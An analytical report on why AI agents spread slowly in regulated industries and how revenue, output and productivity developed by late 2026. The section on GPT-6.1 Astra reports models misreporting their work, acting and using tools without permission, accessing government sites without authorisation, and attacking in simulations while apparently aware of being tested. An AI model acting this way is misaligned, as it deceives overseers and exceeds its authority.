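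Three quarters of the interviewed teams had no fixed set of test questions with known answers. Little data is public in regulated fields, so two teams spent months collecting and labelling their own. Programming agents can check their code by compiling it and running tests, but the insurance team might learn of an error only when someone lost money or a patient's approval came late.

### What the builders found hardest

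Pan and colleagues also asked builders to rank five kinds of challenge. The table shows how many ranked each one first. The last row combines two categories, and its figure is the total minus the other rows.

| Challenge | Ranked first | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Core technical performance | 38% | Reliability, speed, growth in use, computing resources |
| Compliance and user trust | 17% | Privacy law, other regulation, users' confidence |
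| Transparency and governance | 3% | Explaining decisions, bias, who is liable |
| Data and model integrity, or integration and validation | About 41% | Poor or changing data, old software, testing, security |

Of the 29 builders who answered, eleven put technical performance first, five put compliance first, and only one put the category containing liability first. This favours unreliability over regulation, but the sample is small. Even if it were random, the true share for compliance could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 35%.

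The categories are also broad. A builder whose agent was accurate but slow would have chosen technical performance, and one whose customers distrusted the agent would have chosen compliance. The two categories in the last row together came first slightly more often than technical performance. This result agrees with what financial firms told the Cambridge researchers about their data.

More seriously, the sample excludes every project that a rule prevented. If a hospital's lawyers rejected an agent before anyone built it, no engineer could describe it in the survey. Projects that teams dropped because the agent kept failing are also missing. The ranking therefore shows what takes the most work once a project has permission and works tolerably well, but not what stopped the others. The 220 responses that Pan and colleagues set aside don't fill this gap, because only 111 people in the whole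 survey said what stage their system had reached.

Pan and colleagues found their respondents through events at Berkeley, a meetup and their own professional networks. The respondents were mostly software and machine-learning engineers, and compliance officers at the same companies might have ranked the challenges differently.

Law came up in the interviews, usually as an influence on the design. Some teams ran open models themselves, either to save money or because regulation stopped them from sharing sensitive data with a supplier. The team that handled medical records signed a contract that forbids the model's supplier from training on them. In at least five cases, a team put an agent into use but had to limit what it could do or how widely they deployed it, because it was difficult to connect to old systems under existing security and compliance requirements.

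### Twelve companies that develop software

*Agentic AI in Industry* (Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) examines why companies don't use agents more widely in software development. The researchers interviewed 16 people at 12 companies, seven of which had more than 1,000 employees. They placed each company on a six-level scale according to the most advanced practice it had in production.

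| Level | Practice | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Employees use tools the company has not provided | 0 |
| 1 | The company provides assistants | 7 |
| 2 | Agents handle specific tasks, such as code review | 4 |
| 3 | Agents pass parts of the work to one another under human direction | 1 |
| 4 | Agents write complete software from a description of what it should do | 0 |
| 5 | Agents monitor, repair and rebuild software on their own | 0 |

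Four of the companies had gone further in experiments than in production. One, for example, gave its staff only assistants but was testing code-review agents that it had not connected to its normal work.

Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues found the same four barriers across the companies. Agents could not get all the relevant information, because it was scattered or there was too much to process at once. They did poorly with material specific to a company, such as its own programming languages and technical terms. Their output varied, and tests could not establish that it did what the developer intended. Finally, companies did not want confidential data to leave their premises, so some ran smaller, less capable models on their own computers.

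Regulation added to the third barrier. The study counts a company as regulated if outside rules constrained its development process or tools. One safety-regulated company had built a group of agents that broke down possible malfunctions, rated their severity and produced a table of requirements. The company kept the system experimental because safety-related work required documented limits on a tool's behaviour, and nobody could provide them for a system whose output varied. One participant said that in that field "you need to know what are the bugs or the weaknesses".

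This supports Yudkowsky's side, since the agents did useful work in the experiment and a company without the requirement could have tried them in production. But the requirement is about reliability, so engineers could meet it by building a system with known limits, or regulators could relax it by accepting weaker evidence. The interviews don't show which would be easier, or whether the agents were safe enough to use.

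Regulation explains less of the human checking. One safety-regulated company required two people to evaluate each code review, but all four companies at Level 2 required at least one person to verify the agents' work. The regulated company would probably have used one reviewer anyway, so regulation explains at most the second.

The sample is small, and one person spoke for each of four large companies. Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues recruited through professional networks, which favoured people who already knew about AI, and they did not observe the work. Still, programming is lightly regulated compared with medicine, and its results are easier to test than those of most office work. If even these companies kept agents to narrow tasks, law is unlikely to have been the main reason.

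### What integration costs in practice

Managers who complain about "integration" may mean any of several expenses, including that of giving the agent the information an experienced employee already has. The requirements, design documents and code for a large product are often stored in separate places and managed by different people. One participant in the twelve-company study said it was unfair to compare agents with developers, because "the agents do not have all the information".

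The safety-regulated company tried to solve this with a search system that follows links between documents. It answered complex questions better than an ordinary search, but staff had to define in advance what it should cover for each purpose. A version on a supplier's servers could reach only the files stored there. Another company used agents to review code in its own programming languages, and said the time to resolve bugs fell from days or weeks to hours. It had put its internal documentation in a database for the agents, but updating the database took a lot of work because the code kept changing. Even a more intelligent model would need somebody to supply these internal details.

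Old software creates a second expense. The only company at Level 3 had most of its work on a single cloud platform and few old systems. That is only one case, but it fits the complaints of banks with old databases. Confidentiality can make the problem worse, because a company that keeps its data on its own computers may have to use a weaker model, which makes more mistakes for people to find. The company's accounts would then show a high cost of checking, even though a rule about data had caused it.

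Adapting to new models is a third expense. Engineers write their instructions and tests around one model, and a newer one can break a working system even if it is better on average. Pan and colleagues found that some teams kept an old model running beside its replacement for this reason. Any extra training would also have to be repeated after each upgrade, which helps explain why 14 of the 20 interviewed teams used models without it. In the twelve-company study, one company needed earlier versions to remain available so that it could reproduce old results, which made their availability an issue in its contracts with suppliers.

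In the earlier example, integration required a single payment of $80,000, which an office with 10,000 tasks a year recovered in one year. Suppose the supplier replaces the model three times a year, and each change costs $20,000 in testing and repairs. The office's annual gain drops from $80,000 to $20,000, and it needs four years to recover the first payment. Rapid progress in AI can therefore delay adoption by making it harder to keep existing systems working. A promise to keep each version available for longer would help, but deregulation or a more accurate model might not.

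The fourth expense is review, which grows with the amount that agents produce. Two participants in the twelve-company study said that on some difficult or unusual tasks, they spent longer checking and debugging the generated code than they would have spent writing it themselves. Another said that agents tended to write more code than the task needed. Participants also worried that they would lose track of their own software as agents wrote it faster than people could read it. Catalini and colleagues predicted this shortage of human checking, and it appeared in software development, where automated tests already do some of the checking.

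### Products that companies delayed, restricted or withdrew

Neither study covers projects that went wrong, but some of those projects became public. The table sorts twelve well-known cases by the main reason the company gave or reporters established. It leaves out launches delayed by regional rules.

| Main reason | Product | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Error | Google's LaMDA | Google announced it in May 2021 but did not open a chatbot to the general public until March 2023 |
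| Error | Meta's Galactica | Meta closed the public demonstration in November 2022 after three days |
| Error | Amazon's Alexa upgrade | Amazon showed it in September 2023 and gave it to the first customers in March 2025 |
| Error | Apple's personalised Siri | Apple announced it in June 2024 and postponed it in March 2025 |
| Error | Apple's news summaries | Apple suspended them in January 2025 |
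| Error, probably | McDonald's drive-through ordering | McDonald's ended its trial with IBM in July 2024 |
| Dishonesty and exceeding instructions | OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI cancelled the release in September 2026 |
| Customer dislike | Klarna's customer service | Klarna began hiring people again in 2025 |
| Cost | OpenAI's GPT-4.5 | OpenAI withdrew it from its service for developers in July 2025 |
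| Security | ChatGPT at Samsung | Samsung banned it on company devices in May 2023 |
| Law | ChatGPT's "Sky" voice | OpenAI withdrew it in May 2024 |
| Misuse | Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic limited it to selected partners in April 2026 |

Google's case shows how errors and institutional caution can together limit a system's use. Google built its chatbot LaMDA well before ChatGPT came out. The Wall Street Journal later reported that executives had refused to let two engineers offer it to the public because it did not meet Google's standards for safety and fairness. The engineers left and founded Character.AI. In December 2022 Google's leaders told staff that wrong answers would damage the company's reputation more than a start-up's.

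They had some reason to worry. In February 2023 an advertisement for Google's Bard chatbot contained a mistake about a space telescope, and the value of Google's parent company fell by about $100 billion in a day. Google opened Bard to the public the following month anyway. The technology was still making mistakes, but ChatGPT had made it riskier to wait. Yudkowsky's forecast allowed for slow companies, but in this case competition led Google to open its chatbot to the public within four months of ChatGPT's release.

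Hallucinations are not enough by themselves to stop a product, even when they are widely known. Meta presented Galactica as a tool for science that could summarise research and write articles. Users soon got it to produce convincing nonsense with invented references, and Meta closed the demonstration. OpenAI released ChatGPT 13 days later. It also invented references, but it stayed online and became one of the fastest-growing products in history. The two companies had made different promises about their products, and Meta had more of a reputation to lose.

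Voice assistants had less room for mistakes because they carry out commands. Rohit Prasad, who led Amazon's work on the new Alexa, told the Financial Times in January 2025 that hallucinations had to be close to zero. Amazon also had to connect a language model to the services that the old Alexa already controlled. An assistant that sometimes fails to set an alarm is a poor replacement, even if it's better at conversation. Bloomberg reported that Apple's new Siri features worked only between two thirds and 80% of the time in tests. Apple postponed them in the United States too, so European law can't explain that delay, though it may have contributed to the one in 2026.

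In December 2024, an Apple summary of BBC notifications contained the false claim that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering an American insurance executive, had shot himself. The BBC complained, and the following month Apple suspended summaries for news and entertainment apps but kept them for other apps. It restored the news summaries within a year, with a warning.

The evidence from restaurants is harder to interpret. McDonald's tested automated ordering at more than 100 drive-throughs, and customers posted videos of the system getting orders badly wrong. When McDonald's ended the trial, it did not cite errors as the reason and said it still expected to use voice ordering. The trial also began in 2021, so it is weak evidence about modern language models. Taco Bell put a newer system in more than 500 drive-throughs. In August 2025, after pranks that included an order for 18,000 cups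 of water, the company said it was reconsidering where to use the system, but it did not abandon the technology.

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in February 2024 that its OpenAI-based assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive said that the company had focused too much on cost, that quality had suffered and that customers should always be able to reach a person. The assistant still handled about two thirds of customers' enquiries, and only the handling of the rest changed, although news reports often described this as a retreat from AI.

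Law was the main reason in only one row of the table, the withdrawal of ChatGPT's "Sky" voice. OpenAI withdrew it after Scarlett Johansson's lawyers asked how the company had made a voice that sounded so much like hers. OpenAI said the voice belonged to another actress. ChatGPT's other voices stayed available. No law required Samsung's ban, which followed engineers pasting confidential code into ChatGPT. GPT-4.5 was expensive to run, and OpenAI told developers that the newer GPT-4.1 did about as well or better for less money.

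### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch it in October. The model was better than earlier ones at completing difficult tasks without help. But according to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had or hadn't done, and more likely to go ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, considered it too unreliable to release safely.

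This case counts as unreliability, but the problem was dishonesty rather than a lack of skill, and an ordinary test of whether the model finished its tasks could have shown an improvement. Dishonesty is particularly damaging because reviewers often start from the agent's own account of its work. In the earlier example, a check that caught 90% of errors left a gain of $8 per task. If misleading reports cut the share caught to 50%, losses from errors would rise from $2 to $10 per task and eliminate the gain, even though the model made no more mistakes.

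No regulator is known to have ordered the cancellation. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) complains that a private company made the decision because governments had no framework for making it. But OpenAI was under pressure. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reports that the week before the cancellation, the company had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions and that some had accessed government websites without authorisation. The cancellation also came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, and Florida had already sued the company. Fear of new rules or further lawsuits may have contributed to the decision.

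Some people suspected a publicity stunt. Jackson doubts this, because users were promising to switch to Anthropic and investors were reacting badly to talk of safety problems. Jackson also points out that GPT-6 Astra, the model already on sale, was not safe by any simple standard. Britain's AI Security Institute had just reported that Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models, although it often seemed aware that it was in a simulation. OpenAI left Astra on the market, so its decision can't have rested only on whether a model sometimes exceeded its instructions.

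The interruption was short. OpenAI planned to reuse the same base model, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared on 17 November, 50 days after the cancellation. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* that stricter requirements are slowing its releases. These requirements haven't removed the problem, since in *CoworkerBench* GPT-6.2 Astra offered an advertiser a slot without the sales manager's approval.

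### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic did not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because of the model's "large increase in capabilities", according to its system card. The company instead gave it to a limited set of partners to strengthen their defences against hackers. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that the model was generally better than Claude Opus 4.6, which was only two months old, and "strikingly capable" of finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic had never before published a system card for a model that it wasn't selling. According to Hybrid Horizons, the partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and Anthropic said that its own safety policy had not required the restriction.

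Neither regulation nor unreliability explains Anthropic's decision to hold the model back. No law prevented the sale, and the model was also more useful than its predecessor for ordinary work. If it had been more reliable at hacking, the case for holding it back would have been stronger. The earlier formula for deployment includes the buyer's gains and losses, but not the danger to other people whose software a buyer might attack. A company that saved $20 on each task would have wanted the model, and Anthropic could have made money by selling it.

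Anthropic declined to sell a working model because of one dangerous ability, although no law forbade the sale. A defender of Yudkowsky's forecast might call this institutional friction, but friction usually means habits and committees that slow down all kinds of projects, and this decision concerned a single model. Private caution held back this family of models first, and regulation followed when the White House objected to Anthropic's plan to give more companies access and the government then ordered the controls of June 2026.

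About two months after the preview, added technical safeguards allowed Anthropic to begin selling Claude Fable 5 to the public, while Claude Mythos 5 at first went only to selected partners. *Behold Mythos!* notes that Anthropic did not consider the safeguards perfect. For most customers, Anthropic's own restriction meant a wait of about two months, during which they could still use its older models.

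OpenAI met the same difficulty that summer. In August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* tied the pace of the company's work to new safeguards. It followed a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early evidence of the hacking ability of OpenAI's model Astra. In September, *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. At that level, a model with the right tools can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's own framework then required stronger safeguards.

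As early as 2019, OpenAI delayed the full version of GPT-2 for nearly nine months because it feared that people would use it to produce fake text. That danger now looks small. Unlike most other obstacles, the fear of misuse can grow as models improve. A better model usually needs less checking, but an attacker may also be able to do more harm with it.

### The cases that nobody reports

Errors account for half of the rows in the table, but they may not account for half of all abandoned uses, because errors are more visible than legal objections. Anyone who sees a false headline on a phone can photograph it, and Air Canada's chatbot became famous over an award of C$812. Legal advice against a project normally stays private, and lawyers tend to intervene before a launch, when the company has no public product to withdraw.

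This could easily make the smaller cause look like the larger one. Suppose lawyers stop 100 projects and errors force companies to withdraw 20 products. If reporters learn of one of the legal vetoes and half of the withdrawals, the public record will contain ten failures caused by errors and one caused by law. A reader would conclude that errors matter ten times as much as law, although law stopped five times as many systems.

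The record also leaves out quiet technical failures, because a firm that tries a model for a month and finds it useless doesn't announce it. Known errors don't always end a deployment either. In March 2024 the news organisation The Markup found that New York City's chatbot for businesses was giving illegal advice, for example that employers could take a share of their workers' tips. The city added warnings and kept the chatbot online. Lists of withdrawn products omit such cases, so they overstate how often a public mistake stops a system.

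Companies also choose which reason to give. A developer may say that a product needs more work rather than admit that its lawyers are worried. The reasons given for the Siri and Alexa delays are more credible than most because senior staff embarrassed both companies by admitting weaknesses in their own products.

Surveys cover some of the projects that companies dropped quietly. In 2025, S&P Global Market Intelligence surveyed more than 1,000 people at companies in North America and Europe. It found that 42% of companies had abandoned most of their AI projects, up from 17% a year before. The obstacles they mentioned most were cost, data privacy and security. Cost and privacy are as ambiguous here as in the surveys of managers.

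## Revenue, productivity and output by late 2026

Revenue from language models grew much faster than most forecasters expected. Yet by late 2026 AI had raised American output by only a fraction of a percent, and economists could hardly find an effect on productivity. Revenue is what customers pay for AI, output (or GDP) is everything an economy produces, and productivity is how much it produces from a given amount of work or equipment. A product can sell very well for several years before it noticeably changes output or productivity.

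### Revenue ahead of the forecasts

The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts their combined annualised revenue (recent revenue extended to a full year) at $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) puts it at about $100 billion by July. Superforecasters, people with very good records of predicting world events, had expected $90 billion by the end of the year.

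Cotra had made the same mistake a year earlier. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, she scored her own forecasts for 2025. She had expected the annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach about $17 billion that December, and it reached $30.5 billion. Part of the error may come from her 2024 starting figure, which was probably too low. But she had overestimated progress on almost every benchmark. If obstacles to deployment had been stronger than she assumed, she would have made the opposite mistakes, overestimating revenue and underestimating benchmark progress.

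The revenue totals combine two accounting methods. When a customer pays $100 for AI through a cloud provider, Anthropic can record the full $100 and list the provider's cut as an expense, while OpenAI records only its own share of some partner sales. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explains that this is why reports in September put OpenAI's annualized revenue at $70 billion, when its own method gave $50 billion. The choice of method changes the total by tens of billions of dollars but hardly affects the comparison with forecasts.

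Annualised revenue also exceeds what a fast-growing company has received. If the two companies' combined annualised revenue rose steadily from $30 billion to $105 billion over seven months, they took in between $35 billion and $40 billion in that time.

You and Bye cite an estimate of almost $200 billion a year for the whole generative AI market, which is less than 0.2% of world output. As Yudkowsky warned, sales can understate what a tool is worth, since a programmer may pay $200 a month for one that saves $2,000 of work. But sales can overstate what AI adds to the economy, because some customers buy it with money they used to spend on other software.

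### What building data centres added to output

AI's clearest effect on GDP so far has come from building and equipping data centres, which is weak evidence of how useful the models are. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate how different the American economy would be without the boom. Spending on data centres and their equipment had reached about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP. By the third quarter of 2026, this spending was above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, but it had raised GDP by only about 0.3%.

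Imports explain most of the difference. Furman assumed that foreign suppliers provided 75% of the extra investment, mainly computers, so only about 0.3% of GDP went to domestic suppliers. A chip made in Taiwan counts towards Taiwan's output, not America's. The rise in share prices also made households richer and more willing to spend. With that effect included, the boom had raised GDP by about 0.6%, or some $200 billion a year. The model doesn't count any productivity gains from using AI. Furman thinks these have begun, but calls the signs of them "debatable and not large".

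Yudkowsky supposed in 2021 that AI spending might add hundreds of billions of dollars a year to world output without changing much else. That was close to what happened. AI spending was more than $400 billion a year above trend, and most of the extra money went to foreign manufacturers. However, higher interest rates probably reduced other kinds of investment.

### The search for a productivity effect

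Productivity grew faster in the industry that makes and uses AI most. According to FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026), output per worker in the American information sector rose 13.7% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with an average of 7.7% a year since 2010. In the whole economy, it rose 2.2%, compared with an average of 1.2%.

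The sector employs only 1.8% of workers, and it includes data centres, which produce a lot with very few staff. Some of the increase may therefore come from renting out more computers rather than from people working better with AI.

The national increase looks smaller on other measures. Output per worker rises when a company buys more machines or runs the ones it has for longer, even if its methods haven't improved. Economists remove these effects to estimate "total factor productivity", the growth that extra labour and equipment can't explain. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* cites a version from the San Francisco Federal Reserve that also adjusts for how intensively workers and machines are used. That measure grew by 0.07% in the year to early 2026, while ordinary labour productivity grew by about 2.5%.

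Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, similarly judged AI's effect on national productivity to be small so far, because most of the recent improvement began before generative AI had spread. They finished most of the analysis in June, so they may have missed effects of the newest agents.

The effect is hard to measure because the national accounts have no separate entry for AI. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) had to infer it from differences between industries. In its main model, AI appears to have raised productivity, but the result depends on how the model is set up.

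Managers mostly reported no effect either. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. *Who Adopts AI?* (Pulito, Pytlikova and colleagues, 2026) reports that 69% of the firms used AI, but over 90% of the firms had seen no material effect on employment or productivity. The survey came out before most of the growth in AI revenue in 2026. By August, American executives were more positive. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) found that use was "widespread but shallow" and that executives reported gains and expected larger ones, although the measured gains were smaller than the ones they perceived.

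Infrequent use could explain much of the missing effect. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that 41% of American workers used generative AI for work in November 2025, but only 12% had used it daily in the previous week. If that 12% saved 5% of their working time and nobody else saved any, the economy would gain 0.6%. Spread over three years, this would be 0.2 percentage points a year, too little to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations. AI could therefore be useful to millions of people without visibly changing the national figures.

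### Coding

Coding, one of Yudkowsky's lightly regulated exceptions, brought in far more than the $320 million a year that Christiano's guess allowed for OpenAI's Codex. Anthropic said in February 2026 that its coding agent, Claude Code, had passed an annual revenue rate of $2.5 billion. In September, Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions, according to Anthropic.

You and Bye suggest that AI revenue grew faster in 2026 because coding agents had crossed a threshold of usefulness around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. The law had allowed companies to use coding agents all along. If they are right, the models' limited ability had been holding back sales in the software industry, and sales rose quickly once it improved. Yudkowsky could accept this without changing his view of medicine or housebuilding.

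Writing more code did not produce a similar increase in finished software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, comparing those who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. It covered three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone. The table shows the combined effect of adopting all three.

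| Measure | Level after adoption, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The economists think people are the bottleneck, because someone still has to review the changes and manage the release. They estimated how easily AI's output can replace human effort in the later stages and got 0.25, on a scale where zero means not at all and one means moderately easily. If code and human effort contribute equally to a stage, unlimited code would raise that stage's output by only about 26% unless people also did more work.

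Researchers also found that developers released more new apps on four app marketplaces from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in the first three months after launch did not rise. The additional apps may be poor, or users may not have found them yet. The data leave out software that companies build for themselves, where the benefits could be larger.

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied about 700 companies and could observe code review directly. After a company adopted coding agents, its engineers wrote 30% more lines of code, but the number of software tasks the company completed hardly changed, and the study rules out an increase of more than 12%. Reviews took longer, and reviewers made more comments and sent back a larger share of the changes. This is some of the best evidence that the effort of checking limits the value of AI, because hardly any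 of these engineers needed an official's permission to release their code.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, argue that software engineering has few regulatory barriers but still needs people to decide what to build and to take responsibility for the result. They doubt that better models alone will remove these limits, and they expect most other professions to change even more slowly. A team might keep a human reviewer for a very reliable agent because customers want somebody to be accountable, which would be partly institutional friction.

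### Companions and translation

Yudkowsky's joke about anime companions came true almost literally in July 2025, when xAI added Ani, an animated character in that style, to its Grok chatbot. The industry remained small. The analytics firm Appfigures estimated that companion apps would earn about $120 million in 2025. Yudkowsky had imagined that they might be worth $100 billion in 2031, and revenue would have to grow more than 800-fold to reach that figure.

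Some people also use general chatbots for companionship, and this use is not included in the app figures. OpenAI researchers found in 2025 that about 2.3% of ChatGPT messages were about relationships, personal reflection, games or role-play. Applying that share to OpenAI's $50 billion would give a little over $1 billion, far below $100 billion.

Neither regulation nor unreliability explains this very well. The lawsuits and state laws came after companion apps had become easy to obtain, and an invented detail matters little in a conversation with an imaginary character. More likely, many people enjoy these products but won't pay much for them.

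In translation, too, use has grown much more than revenue. Google said in 2025 that people translated about a trillion words a month with its tools, mostly for free. DeepL, the best-known specialist company, was valued at $2 billion in 2024. Yudkowsky doubted that even superhuman translation would do much for world output. In an earlier study of eBay, better machine translation raised American sellers' exports to Spanish-speaking Latin America by about 11%, which suggests that language is still a significant barrier to trade. But eBay already handled payment and helped with delivery, so language made up more of the remaining barrier than it usually does.

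Professional translators have lost work. The economists Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes estimated that the United States would have had about 28,000 more translating jobs by 2023 without machine translation. The remaining translators often correct machine drafts. The law requires this in a few cases. American health providers, for instance, must have a qualified person review machine translations of critical documents. Most publishers and companies face no such rule, but a buyer who can't read the translation has no easy way to find the mistakes.

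### Regulation or ease of checking

We can't tell from coding whether light regulation or easy testing matters more, because coding has both. Creative work separates the two better, since anyone can publish a novel but no automated test can establish that it is good. Demirer, Musolff and Yang cite a study which found that language models tripled the number of new books on Amazon between 2022 and 2025, while average quality fell. Another study they cite found a large increase in supply on a marketplace for stock images.

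The rapid growth fits Yudkowsky's theory, because nobody needed a licence. It contradicts the simplest version of the rival theory, in which people use AI only where checking its work takes little time or money, but it fits Catalini and colleagues' prediction that sellers will skip the checks when others are harmed by the mistakes. A bad novel costs its publisher almost nothing but wastes the reader's time. Business translation is also lightly regulated and hard to check, but a company suffers if its contract or manual is wrong, so it has more reason to keep a translator.

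Allen reports that 63% of workers in finance used generative AI for work, about the same as the 62% in professional services, while health care lagged behind. Finance and health care both have many rules, so the amount of regulation can't explain the difference between them. Much of it may come from the kind of work, since nurses spend less of the day on documents than bank staff do. Official statistics also don't count drug companies and research laboratories, which probably use a lot of AI, as health care.

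The opposite test of the theories would be a task that is heavily regulated but easy to check. The closest example is prescription renewal, where permission was the main obstacle outside Utah. Light regulation therefore seems to allow fast growth even without good checks, while strict licensing can prevent use even where checking is fairly easy. In a third common situation, seen at software companies, people use the models heavily but the work of checking limits what they gain.

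### The expectations of 2021

Christiano expected that AI might eventually earn a few hundred billion dollars a year by drawing on existing technology budgets. The industry was close to that within five years, at almost $200 billion. Yudkowsky's model would have been clearly wrong in a world with trillions of dollars of investment and probably trillions in revenue.

*Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) reports that Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet spent over $400 billion on capital investment in 2025 and were heading for more than $800 billion in 2026, though not all of it was for AI. The paper projects $10.3 trillion of investment in American AI data centres between 2025 and 2032. That would average 3.6% of GDP a year, a larger share than the railway boom took.

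Revenue in the trillions is still a forecast. Bernstein and Cummings (2026), in *A Budding Consensus on AI Revenues*, report that Callum Williams of The Economist compared several estimates, including theirs, of what companies must earn to justify their spending. The estimates were close, at $2.4–3.0 trillion of additional AI revenue a year by 2030, or five to six times current revenue on the broadest definition. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue would pass $1 trillion in a little over two years if it tripled every year. You and Bye don't treat that pace as a forecast, since growth usually slows as companies get larger. Many investors will lose money if revenue doesn't reach the trillions before AGI arrives, and if it does, that will be strong evidence against Yudkowsky's view.

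On output, his forecast of business as usual has held so far. World output was still growing by about 3% a year, far below the 19% needed for Christiano's four-year doubling. The lower threshold, a single year of 10% growth before AGI arrives, had no deadline, so Christiano could still be right about it, and Yudkowsky's side can't be confirmed until AGI arrives. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, think growth above 10% in advanced economies is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and consider 4–5% a more reasonable expectation. They are very optimistic about what AI will be able to do, but base their doubts on how economies grow.
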